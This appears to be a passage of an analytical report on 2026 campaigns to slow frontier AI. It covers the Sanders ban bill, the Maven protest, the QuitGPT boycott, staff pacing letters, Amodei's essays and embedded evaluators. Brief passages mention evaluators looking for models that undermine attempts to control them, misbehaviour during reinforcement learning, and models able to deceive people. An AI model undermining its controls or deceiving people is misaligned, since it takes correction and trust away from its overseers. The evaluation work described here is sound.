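Most American polls suggest that the public doesn't need much persuading. In a July 2023 YouGov poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024. The Future of Life Institute's own 2026 poll on superintelligence suggests that public support remains high.

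Agreement of this kind doesn't show that people care enough to act. The 2023 polls on a pause had the same weakness. In a funding proposal on Manifund, Social Change Lab says that majorities tell pollsters they are worried but few people take part in campaigns, and that there is almost no research on how to close this gap. It proposes an experiment in Britain and the United States to compare messages about jobs, warfare, surveillance and extinction, and to measure whether people then sign a petition or join a group. This would test something much closer to what campaigns need than either of the 2026 studies did.

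The number of emails sent to lawmakers is a rough measure of effort. ControlAI, which has fewer than 15 staff, says that more than 30,000 people in Britain and the United States had used its tools to send over 160,000 messages by January 2026. That is a lot for a group its size, but the senders are a tiny share of the two countries' voters, and they sent about five messages each on average.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

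Senator Bernie Sanders announced the proposed American ban on superintelligent AI on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI released its Astra model. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Representative Greg Casar introduced the companion bill in the House.

Landes describes the act's three main parts in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*. The act would permanently prohibit superintelligence, create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, and pause work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal safety and review process is running. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

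The pause would constrain developers much sooner than the ban. Its threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so it would cover some models that California doesn't count as frontier models. But its length would depend on the government. An administration that disliked the pause could end it within months by setting up a quick, undemanding review, while a more worried one could take years.

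The draft bill that ControlAI has shared with both parties in Congress is narrower. It would ban superintelligence but allow other AI development, including for defence. That might attract more Republicans, and Miotti likes to quote Vice President J.D. Vance's advice to AI companies: "if you're building Frankenstein, stop". The companies would also have less reason to oppose the bill in the short run, since none of them would have to stop work immediately.

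The Sanders bill had no cosponsors in early September, according to Forkast. Both versions were still in committee after the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won control of the House and Senate. The result helps the bill's chances of getting a hearing, but Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce it because unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. If it did pass, Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. It is very unlikely to become law before the 2028 presidential election.

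Local votes in the midterms do little to change this. Voters approved about 33 measures restricting data centres, but mostly because of electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. A member of Congress could side with those voters without supporting a ban on superintelligence.

Industry also has far more money to spend on Congress than the campaigners do. Center for AI Safety's *Big Tech Launches $100 Million pro-AI Super PAC* reports that technology executives and investors put more than $100 million behind a super PAC in 2025. A super PAC can spend without limit on elections as long as it doesn't give the money to candidates. García Martínez puts the total at up to $200 million across two such funds, meant to unseat politicians who didn't support AI development enough. The Democratic victory doesn't show that the money failed, because a super PAC can back friendly candidates in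 either party.

García Martínez also quotes a count of 299 federal lobbyists working for Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024. The count overstates the opposition to an AI ban, since Amazon's 126 lobbyists, the most of the four, also work on taxes, deliveries and labour law. OpenAI, whose business is almost entirely AI, had 18 lobbyists, still about 15 times the staff ControlAI later had for briefing Congress.

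## Refusing to work or buy: Project Maven and the QuitGPT boycott

Engineers can refuse work they object to and customers can stop paying, even when lobbyists protect a company from Congress. In 2018 Google employees tried to end the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. In 2026 a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to stop using ChatGPT. Both campaigns mainly aimed to change whom a company worked for and what its customers could do with AI, and neither asked anyone to build AI more slowly.

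### Google's part in Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to analyze drone footage faster. The software searched the footage for vehicles and other objects, according to Android Authority, and American forces had reportedly already used technology from the project against Islamic State. Gizmodo revealed in March 2018 that Google was helping, as Gray (2018) recounts in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*. Google's share was reportedly worth about $9 million at first, a small amount for a company with more than $100 billion in annual revenue.

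In a letter that the Guardian published as *We work for Google* (2018), employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel Maven and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. They accepted that the software wouldn't launch weapons, but objected to helping with surveillance that could lead to killing. In an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2018), they also warned of damage to Google's "ability to compete for talent".

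Managers had evidently pointed out that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too. According to Common Dreams (2018), the signatories replied that this didn't make the work any less risky for Google, whose history and reach set it apart. That is a good answer for people who want their own employer out of the business of war, but not for those who want the Pentagon to go without the software.

The letter had about 3,100 signatures in early April and nearly 4,000 later. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees, so fewer than one in twenty signed. Far fewer resigned. An open letter of support from more than 700 academics, published by Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, cites Gizmodo's count of more than a dozen, while Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, writes of dozens. The lower figure is closer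 to the original reporting. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* reports that those who left objected to the ethics of the work and also complained that executives had become less open and paid less attention to employees' objections.

Google defended the project at first, but in early June it told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. A few days later Pichai published AI principles in which Google ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, as well as surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

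The employees got less than they asked for. Pichai said Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue, as AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported. He did not explain how anyone would hold Google to the principles, according to CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance*.

The evidence that the protest caused the decision is stronger than the evidence for the effect of any march or letter about AI so far. Google reversed itself within weeks of the resignations, and Gizmodo reported that the head of its cloud business had told staff the backlash had been terrible for the company. There is no obvious alternative explanation, such as a technical failure.

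### Palantir takes over, and Google drops its pledge

Pi and colleagues, who studied 43 challenges to AI systems, write that employee protests halted Google's Project Maven contracts. This is accurate, but the Pentagon continued the project without Google. By the end of 2019 the data company Palantir had taken over Google's work, according to Business Insider. In their letter, the employees had named Palantir as one of the military contractors whose ranks Google would join. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the Maven Smart System, the programme's later form, and in 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

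Chappidi and Singh define abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop building or using an AI system. Google abandoned Maven in that sense, but the Pentagon didn't. Changing suppliers may have delayed the Pentagon, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Google's pledge lasted almost seven years. On 4 February 2025 it published new principles without the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, another Google executive, explained the change in a blog post, writing that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. The new principles still mention human oversight and international law but don't exclude weapons. That July the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

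The employees had seen the danger, so they asked for a policy that Google would enforce. But Google wrote the policy itself, and no law, contract or outside body prevented the company from changing it. By 2025 its rivals also had military customers, so refusing military work would have cost Google more than the $9 million it gave up in 2018.

### How QuitGPT started

QuitGPT began in late January 2026 with a complaint about political donations. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's super PAC. Their donations made up almost a quarter of what the super PAC raised in the second half of 2025, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The organisers, dozens of left-leaning people in their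 teens and twenties, also objected that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations, used an OpenAI model to screen job applicants' résumés.

On its website, QuitGPT promised to end the boycott when OpenAI's executives committed to stop all donations to Trump, Republicans and the industry's super PAC. The organisers argued that OpenAI was vulnerable because it lost three times what it earned, and that making an example of ChatGPT would lead other chief executives to "think twice before they get in bed with Trump". From the start, they directed OpenAI's customers to small assistants such as Confer and Lumo, but also to Gemini and Claude, which are made by Google and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main competitors at the frontier.

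A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon then gave the boycott a second cause. In February the Pentagon demanded unrestricted access to Claude. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), it threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk if the company refused, which would end Anthropic's federal contracts and stop companies that work with the government from working with it. Anthropic would not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. It lost its contract on 27 February, and the next day Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded app in the United States, as Axios reported in *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

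OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon that weekend. The headline of Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (2026) put the contract at $200 million. QuitGPT's organisers later also demanded that OpenAI bar anyone from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

Some consumers switched from OpenAI to Anthropic just as the military work moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Anthropic had not rejected all military work, though. A commenter on *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on an effective altruism forum, pointed out that in December the company had agreed to let the government use its models for missile and cyber defence.

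### What the campaign counted

QuitGPT had about 17,000 sign-ups on its website in mid-February. By 2 March it claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken action (Farrant, 2026, *'Cancel ChatGPT'*). By June it claimed four million.

The count grew partly because it covered more than cancellations. The first sign-up page asked people whether they had cancelled or would stop using the chatbot. Later totals also included people who had shared news of the boycott on social media, according to FOX 4 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal*. QuitGPT told visitors it based the four million on website signatures, share counts and "credible app usage data", according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. Someone who signed and shared a post might be counted twice, and someone who shared one without ever paying for ChatGPT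 would still be counted.

Psst.org, a non-profit that helps tech workers disclose information, interviewed QuitGPT's organisers in *Raving Against the Machine*. Its introduction credits the campaign with getting over four million people to cancel their subscriptions. But the organisers estimated that it had directly caused over 200,000 cancellations, and put its membership at four and a half million. Psst.org did not verify either of their figures.

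Even 200,000 cancellations would be a small loss for OpenAI. At the standard price of $20 a month, they would cost it about $48 million a year, and they amount to about 0.4 per cent of the more than 50 million consumer subscribers OpenAI reported in February. The organisers also said that the cancellations had cut OpenAI's market capitalisation by $1.5 billion, but its shares were not traded on a stock exchange at the time, so there was no market price to show such a fall.

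### What happened to ChatGPT

Independent data confirm a backlash against ChatGPT, especially in the first few days. Sensor Tower, a company that tracks apps, measured a 295 per cent rise in American uninstalls of ChatGPT on 28 February compared with the day before, according to Lee (2026) in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. QuitGPT's organisers told Psst.org that the rise was almost 600 per cent. One-star reviews rose by 775 per cent the same day.

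Big percentages like these measure a surge from a low starting point. Deleting an app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and a person who deletes it can still use the website. The number of people using ChatGPT changed much less:

| Measure | Around the Pentagon deal | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US uninstalls of ChatGPT | Up 295% on 28 February (Lee) | Peaked at about 200% above average in the week of 9–15 March, then fell back close to average by June |
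| US daily users of the ChatGPT app | Down 13% on 28 February, but only 2% on the previous week (Lee) | Down 12% from the start of the year (Apptopia) |
| US downloads | Claude ahead of ChatGPT on 1–5 March | ChatGPT ahead every day since, by a smaller margin than before |
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | More than 900 million in February | 1.2 billion in September and October |

Huang (2026), who also works for Sensor Tower, reported the March peak and the comparison of downloads in *State of AI 2026*. TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon* reported the return towards normal. The weekly totals are OpenAI's own, listed in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The same list shows paying customers rising from about 59 million in February, including businesses, to more than 100 million in December.

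ChatGPT might have grown faster without the boycott. The analytics agency Graphite found that visits barely grew for seven months before jumping almost 20 per cent to a record 61.35 billion in September, according to *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). A boycott could help explain that flat stretch. But OpenAI had already missed a growth target before QuitGPT existed. It had wanted a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and didn't get close until the following July, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026).

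ChatGPT was also already losing market share. In the spring, The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* cited figures from Similarweb, which measures web traffic. ChatGPT's share of visits had dropped from 77 to 57 per cent in a year, while Gemini's had risen from 6 to 25 per cent. Google was not involved in the Pentagon dispute, and The Decoder attributes Gemini's gains to Google's promotion of it on Android phones.

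### Where the customers went

Claude gained most visibly from the dispute. Its traffic share rose from 2.2 to 6 per cent in a month. Huang reports that many people who uninstalled ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026) instead concludes that Claude was "not stealing consumers on mobile from ChatGPT", because most people with Claude also used ChatGPT and that share was growing.

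Apptopia's own percentages allow a rough check. Between January and May, the share of ChatGPT's American app users who also used Claude rose from 1.4 to 3.7 per cent. The share of Claude's users who also used ChatGPT rose from 58.3 to 65.8 per cent. Together these give the number of Claude users for every 100 ChatGPT users, with and without ChatGPT:

| For every 100 people using the ChatGPT app | January | May |
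|---|---|---|
| Use both apps | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| Use Claude in total (1.4 ÷ 0.583 and 3.7 ÷ 0.658) | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| Use Claude but not ChatGPT | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Most of the new Claude users kept ChatGPT, but the number who used only Claude almost doubled, so Apptopia's conclusion is a little too strong. Even if all the additional Claude-only users had deleted ChatGPT in protest, they would equal about 1 per cent of ChatGPT's American app users. This calculation leaves out people who switched on the web, where Claude is stronger, and people who left ChatGPT for Gemini or stopped using chatbots.

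Some of the switchers were paying customers. Indagari, which analyses card payments by about 28 million American consumers, found that Claude's paying users had grown by roughly 75 per cent since January, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Growth continued after a spike in March. The dispute wasn't the only cause. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* credits Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements with an 11 per cent rise in daily users and notes that fewer new users were leaving.

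The QuitGPT boycott did little to slow frontier AI, because the money that left OpenAI mostly went to Anthropic or Google, which also train frontier models. QuitGPT's organisers wouldn't see that as a failure, since they describe themselves to Psst.org as "not an anti-AI movement". Customers who give up AI altogether take money from the whole industry, but few appear to have done so.

### What OpenAI changed

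Within days, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" its announcement and said he would amend the contract to rule out using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens. He also called the government's treatment of Anthropic a very bad decision, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*.

The amendment partly meets QuitGPT's demand on surveillance. The boycott may have contributed, but it coincided with pressure from OpenAI's employees, which the organisers also credit. A contract term is more binding than a blog post, but only the parties to the contract can enforce it, and OpenAI's customers are not among them.

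OpenAI kept the contract. The organisers were still waiting for a commitment on donations, their original demand, when they spoke to Psst.org. The boycott was still running in June.

### Scarce staff and easy switching

Maven was an unusually favourable case for employees. Google was competing for a small number of AI specialists, and dozens of the signatories were senior engineers. The contract was small and about to expire, so managers could easily give it up without breaking it. Later protests were less successful. In April 2024 employees held sit-ins against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract that Google and Amazon have with the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people, by the protesters' count, and kept the contract.

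Consumers are easier to replace than workers, so a boycott needs a lot of them. QuitGPT's supporters thought many people would join because quitting was so simple. The Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* cites the 1977 boycott of Nestlé and the 2023 boycott of Bud Light beer, which had one clear target and plenty of substitutes. The sociologist Dana Fisher told MIT Technology Review that a small wave of cancellations rarely sways a company, but that enough cancellations can create pressure.

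Unlike beer drinkers, most ChatGPT users don't pay. In February, about 59 million of its more than 900 million weekly users did, or roughly one in fifteen. When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses someone to show ads to and perhaps a future subscriber, but saves the cost of answering their questions. Easy switching helps OpenAI too, since a customer who left over the Pentagon deal can come back in seconds or use ChatGPT alongside a competitor.

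QuitGPT's early supporters often had other reasons to leave ChatGPT. Alfred Stephen, a software developer in Singapore, was already fed up with its coding when he heard about Brockman's donation, which he called the last straw. People like Stephen are easier for a boycott to recruit, but they might have cancelled anyway.

### Contracts that rule out a refusal

Governments have noticed that their suppliers are open to this kind of pressure. When Israel awarded the Nimbus contract in 2021, a lawyer for its finance ministry said the terms barred Google and Amazon from shutting down services under boycott pressure or denying them to particular parts of the government. The Guardian reported in 2025 that the companies also could not suspend Israel's access for breaking their terms of service. Under terms like these, even managers who agreed with protesting staff would have to break the contract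 to meet the staff's demands.

Microsoft, which had lost the bidding for Nimbus, had more freedom. In September 2025 it cut an Israeli military unit off from some of its cloud services, after the Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store Palestinians' intercepted phone calls.

The United States went further with Anthropic and punished it for refusing to sign. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus for its public share offering, which says that Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and that it might lose material revenue as a result. A California court found that one version of the label was unconstitutional retaliation, but in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld another, two to one. The law firm Herbert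 Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk.

That argument makes a supplier's power to refuse a reason for the government to avoid it. A developer now has to weigh its staff's or customers' demands against the loss of federal work, and perhaps of business with other federal contractors. Anthropic refused anyway and gained consumers, so the threat doesn't always work. But employees and customers have the most influence before a company signs a contract or when one comes up for renewal, as Maven did in 2018.

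## AI company employees who asked for a slower pace in 2026

In July 2026, staff at frontier AI companies asked for a way to slow AI down. Many of their managers signed the request, whereas the Google employees who opposed Project Maven were arguing with theirs.

Employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July. The signatories think that developers may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools for pacing that research, but did not list them. The tools would presumably include ways to measure how quickly a lab's models are improving and to check that a rival has slowed down.

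### Who signed the July letter

The list had 1,171 names at one point and 1,224 soon afterwards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, reproduced Andrew Trask's count of the signatures from three large employers on the evening of publication:

| Company | Employees | Signatures | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5,567 | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 10,473 | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 10,219 | 199 | 1.9% |
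| Together | 26,259 | 1,095 | 4.2% |

Trask took the employee numbers from LinkedIn. They presumably include people who sell AI as well as those who build it, so the share among researchers is probably higher. The overall share is close to the just under 5 per cent of Alphabet's staff who signed the Maven letter.

But the July letter put much less pressure on the employers. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Employees who signed it were joining management in an appeal to Washington and weren't threatening to do anything themselves. The letter was valuable as evidence that people who build these systems are worried about them.

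Some signatories wanted more than the letter requested. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a deadly race in which nobody would stop alone. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate rather than wait for the government. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, was more cautious. He said he didn't know whether or when anyone would need to slow AI down, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan.

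The White House met with developers a week later about a different problem. According to Nolan, the meeting was meant to end confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models.

### The September essay and the replies

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in early September. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

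Days later, on 12 September, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he had dismissed the idea of a pause because he didn't see what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that period were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he compares studying their safety to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He argues that current models are capable enough to show how AI goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

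He committed Anthropic only to the first step of his plan, letting outside evaluators work inside the company with about the same access as an employee. He recommended the second and third steps, industry-wide limits and worldwide coordination.

Sam Altman agreed with Anthropic's CEO that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, and he promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators on similar terms. He said pacing had been a major subject of discussion inside OpenAI in the preceding weeks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call.

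Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", but he later said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That qualification matters because a lab that stops releasing models can still use them to build their successors, the process that worries Amodei most. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* concluded that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan.

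Several members of Congress thought it was too weak. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) quotes Representative Ro Khanna, who wanted a pause on AI that improves itself and criminal penalties for developers whose systems break the law. Representative Ted Lieu asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could switch off its models and agents.

### Evaluators inside the labs

Amodei took the idea of embedded evaluators partly from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's staff. Every stronger form of pacing depends on such evaluators or something similar, because outsiders cannot tell whether a lab has slowed down without access to it.

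Anthropic started embedded evaluation with the consultancy Accenture on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic would pay Accenture, while admitting that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has some reason to want the models to look safe.

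METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, is a more convincing choice. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give METR employee-like access and that METR would publish its results (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)). Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, needs Anthropic's approval before it publishes anything.

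OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, nine weeks after Altman's promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* covers the protocols for the work, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what the assessors may see, including source code, training data and copies of models saved during training. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models undermine attempts to control them.

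The evaluators have narrower access than OpenAI's employees. If an employee whom the company hasn't pre-approved approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. This is awkward because the programme followed an appeal by worried employees, the people an evaluator would most want to hear from in private. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

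In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms did not meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI linked the programme to the September accord with Trump and did not mention the pledge. The accord is easier to satisfy because it requires only an external auditor or evaluator and doesn't require any particular level of access.

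Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the accord alongside Anthropic and OpenAI. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei published the second part of his essay. The company had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's protection against theft and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued, that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety work and similar jobs, and that more than 100 others would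 follow. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it got better at detecting misuse.

Anthropic's six-week delay came closest to a slower pace of anything that followed the July letter. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word that training would otherwise have started in November, and large training runs slip for many reasons. METR's team may be able to check the claim. Six weeks is only about 6 to 12 per cent of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

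One of the experiments is a waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, its researchers may not use that model to make the next one more capable, though they may use it for safety work. Amodei wants a law with a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The effect of a wait depends on how long each generation of models takes to build. If a generation takes *T* days, and no useful work on the next one happens during a wait of *W* days, the pace falls by *W* ÷ (*T* + *W*):

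| Time to build one generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% slower | 25% slower | 33% slower |
| 60 days | 19% slower | 50% slower | 60% slower |
| 20 days | 41% slower | 75% slower | 82% slower |

These figures are upper limits, because researchers can keep working on the next model with older ones while they wait. The rule slows a developer only slightly when each generation takes many months, so Anthropic's own 14-day version probably has almost no effect on the pace today. It would slow development much more if AI ever shortened generations to weeks. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which is a fair description.

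Anthropic and OpenAI would risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed to hold back their products, because they are competitors. Lawyers have written guides to this problem, such as *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

By early December the main companies stood as follows:

| Company | What it committed to | What its leaders recommended | What it had carried out |
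|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators with employee-like access; the accord | Industry-wide limits on pace; a legal waiting period; talks with China | METR at work inside the company; next model delayed by at least six weeks; 14-day wait on trial |
| OpenAI | Evaluators with employee-like access; the accord | Government-led work on tools for pacing | Agreements with four evaluators, on narrower terms than Altman promised |
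| Google | The accord | A standards body that sees models 30 days before launch | – |
| xAI | The accord | Keeping new capabilities from the public | – |

### What moved the companies

Putting the events in order makes some explanations less likely.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | Anthropic says the world should have the option to slow down; Amodei asks for binding audits |
| 28 July | Employees publish their letter |
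| Early September | Coxon resigns |
| 12 September | Amodei's first essay; Altman and Musk reply |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the accord |
| 8 October | Yoshua Bengio urges safety-minded staff to leave frontier labs |
| 15 October | METR starts work at Anthropic |
| 3 November | Midterm elections |
| 16 November | OpenAI signs agreements with four evaluators |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading |
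| 30 November | Amodei's second essay and the six-week delay |

The staff letter can't explain everything Anthropic asked for, because some of it came earlier. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and the regulatory framework Anthropic published with it already included mandatory outside testing and an agency with the power to block dangerous models. The Decoder covers both in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The demand to slow down was new in September.

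The letter may have helped with that, since Amodei used its phrase and linked to it. But he and several of his co-founders had signed it, so it is hard to separate the staff's opinion from management's at Anthropic. Altman's remark about weeks of internal discussion is better evidence that opinion inside a company mattered, though he didn't say who started the discussion.

Coxon resigned so close to the essay's publication that the resignation could have affected its timing. It is less likely to have led to the plan, which Amodei had probably begun drafting by then. The summer's incidents with AI agents came before the essay and gave the companies an obvious reason for concern. Street protests had gone on for three years without drawing a comparable response, and nothing in the order of events links them to what happened in September.

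The elections came too late to cause the first essay, unless Amodei was anticipating them. They more plausibly explain the second, which appeared four weeks after Democrats won both chambers, when a milder bill might head off a stricter one. Casar, whose own bill would ban superintelligence, responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

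Commercial interest is the hardest cause to test, because it can explain almost any behaviour. Anthropic was ahead and could gain from a rule that made rivals wait, while Musk's company was behind and could gain if the leaders slowed down. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. Looking responsible might attract some investors, but a promise to slow down might frighten others. When Anthropic announced the delay, its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Investors evidently didn't think a six-week delay would cost much, or they liked something else in the announcement.

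The share of staff who signed was highest at Anthropic, lower at OpenAI and lowest at Google DeepMind. The companies' voluntary steps follow the same order, which is weak evidence that the signatures had some influence. Google, which did the least, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI had the most notorious incident but did less than Anthropic, so incidents alone don't explain who acted. With only three companies, though, the pattern could easily have an older cause, such as Anthropic's habit of recruiting people who worry about safety. Internal documents would be better evidence, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, might make some public.

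### Do the rules favour the companies that proposed them?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. The term usually means that an industry controls the agency or rules that are supposed to restrain it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video start-up Argil, made the same complaint. According to Freedom Bunker, he argues that rules aimed at labs with many lawyers let those incumbents write the rules and keep competitors out. He also calls the plan "Skynet with a press office" and objects that Amodei worries about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could shut it down.

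Karpf wants regulation but objects to the companies writing it, and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and boasting about the size of its future market.

The terms of the proposals are some evidence against the charge that Anthropic is trying to capture its regulator. Its June framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups, probably including Argil, would be exempt. In November Amodei also asked that states remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than Congress, and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally want the opposite on both points.

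A narrower version of the objection still holds. The rules would begin to apply to a newcomer just as it started to threaten the leaders, and a limit on pace helps whoever is ahead when the limit takes effect. The big companies also have better access to officials. Nolan reported in August that smaller labs were unhappy about a private rulebook.

Mowshowitz supports most of the plan and worries more about enforcement. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy of its own. He expects that a developer acting in bad faith could write a risk report that satisfied the law and changed nothing. An agency that could stop a training run would be harder to satisfy with paperwork, if it had staff who could understand what they were reviewing.

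### The China objection

Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would overtake the United States if it paused AI development depends on the size of the American lead. He estimated that American developers usually lead Chinese models by at most six to 12 months and each other by at most a few months, which is why he called a six-week delay very substantial.

On those numbers, about four such delays would use up a six-month lead and nearly nine would use up a year's, if Chinese developers kept going at full speed. They would probably slow somewhat too, because they copy the leader, so the lead would shrink by less than the length of each delay. Amodei also wants to widen the lead by tightening controls on chip exports and limiting China's remote access to data centres.

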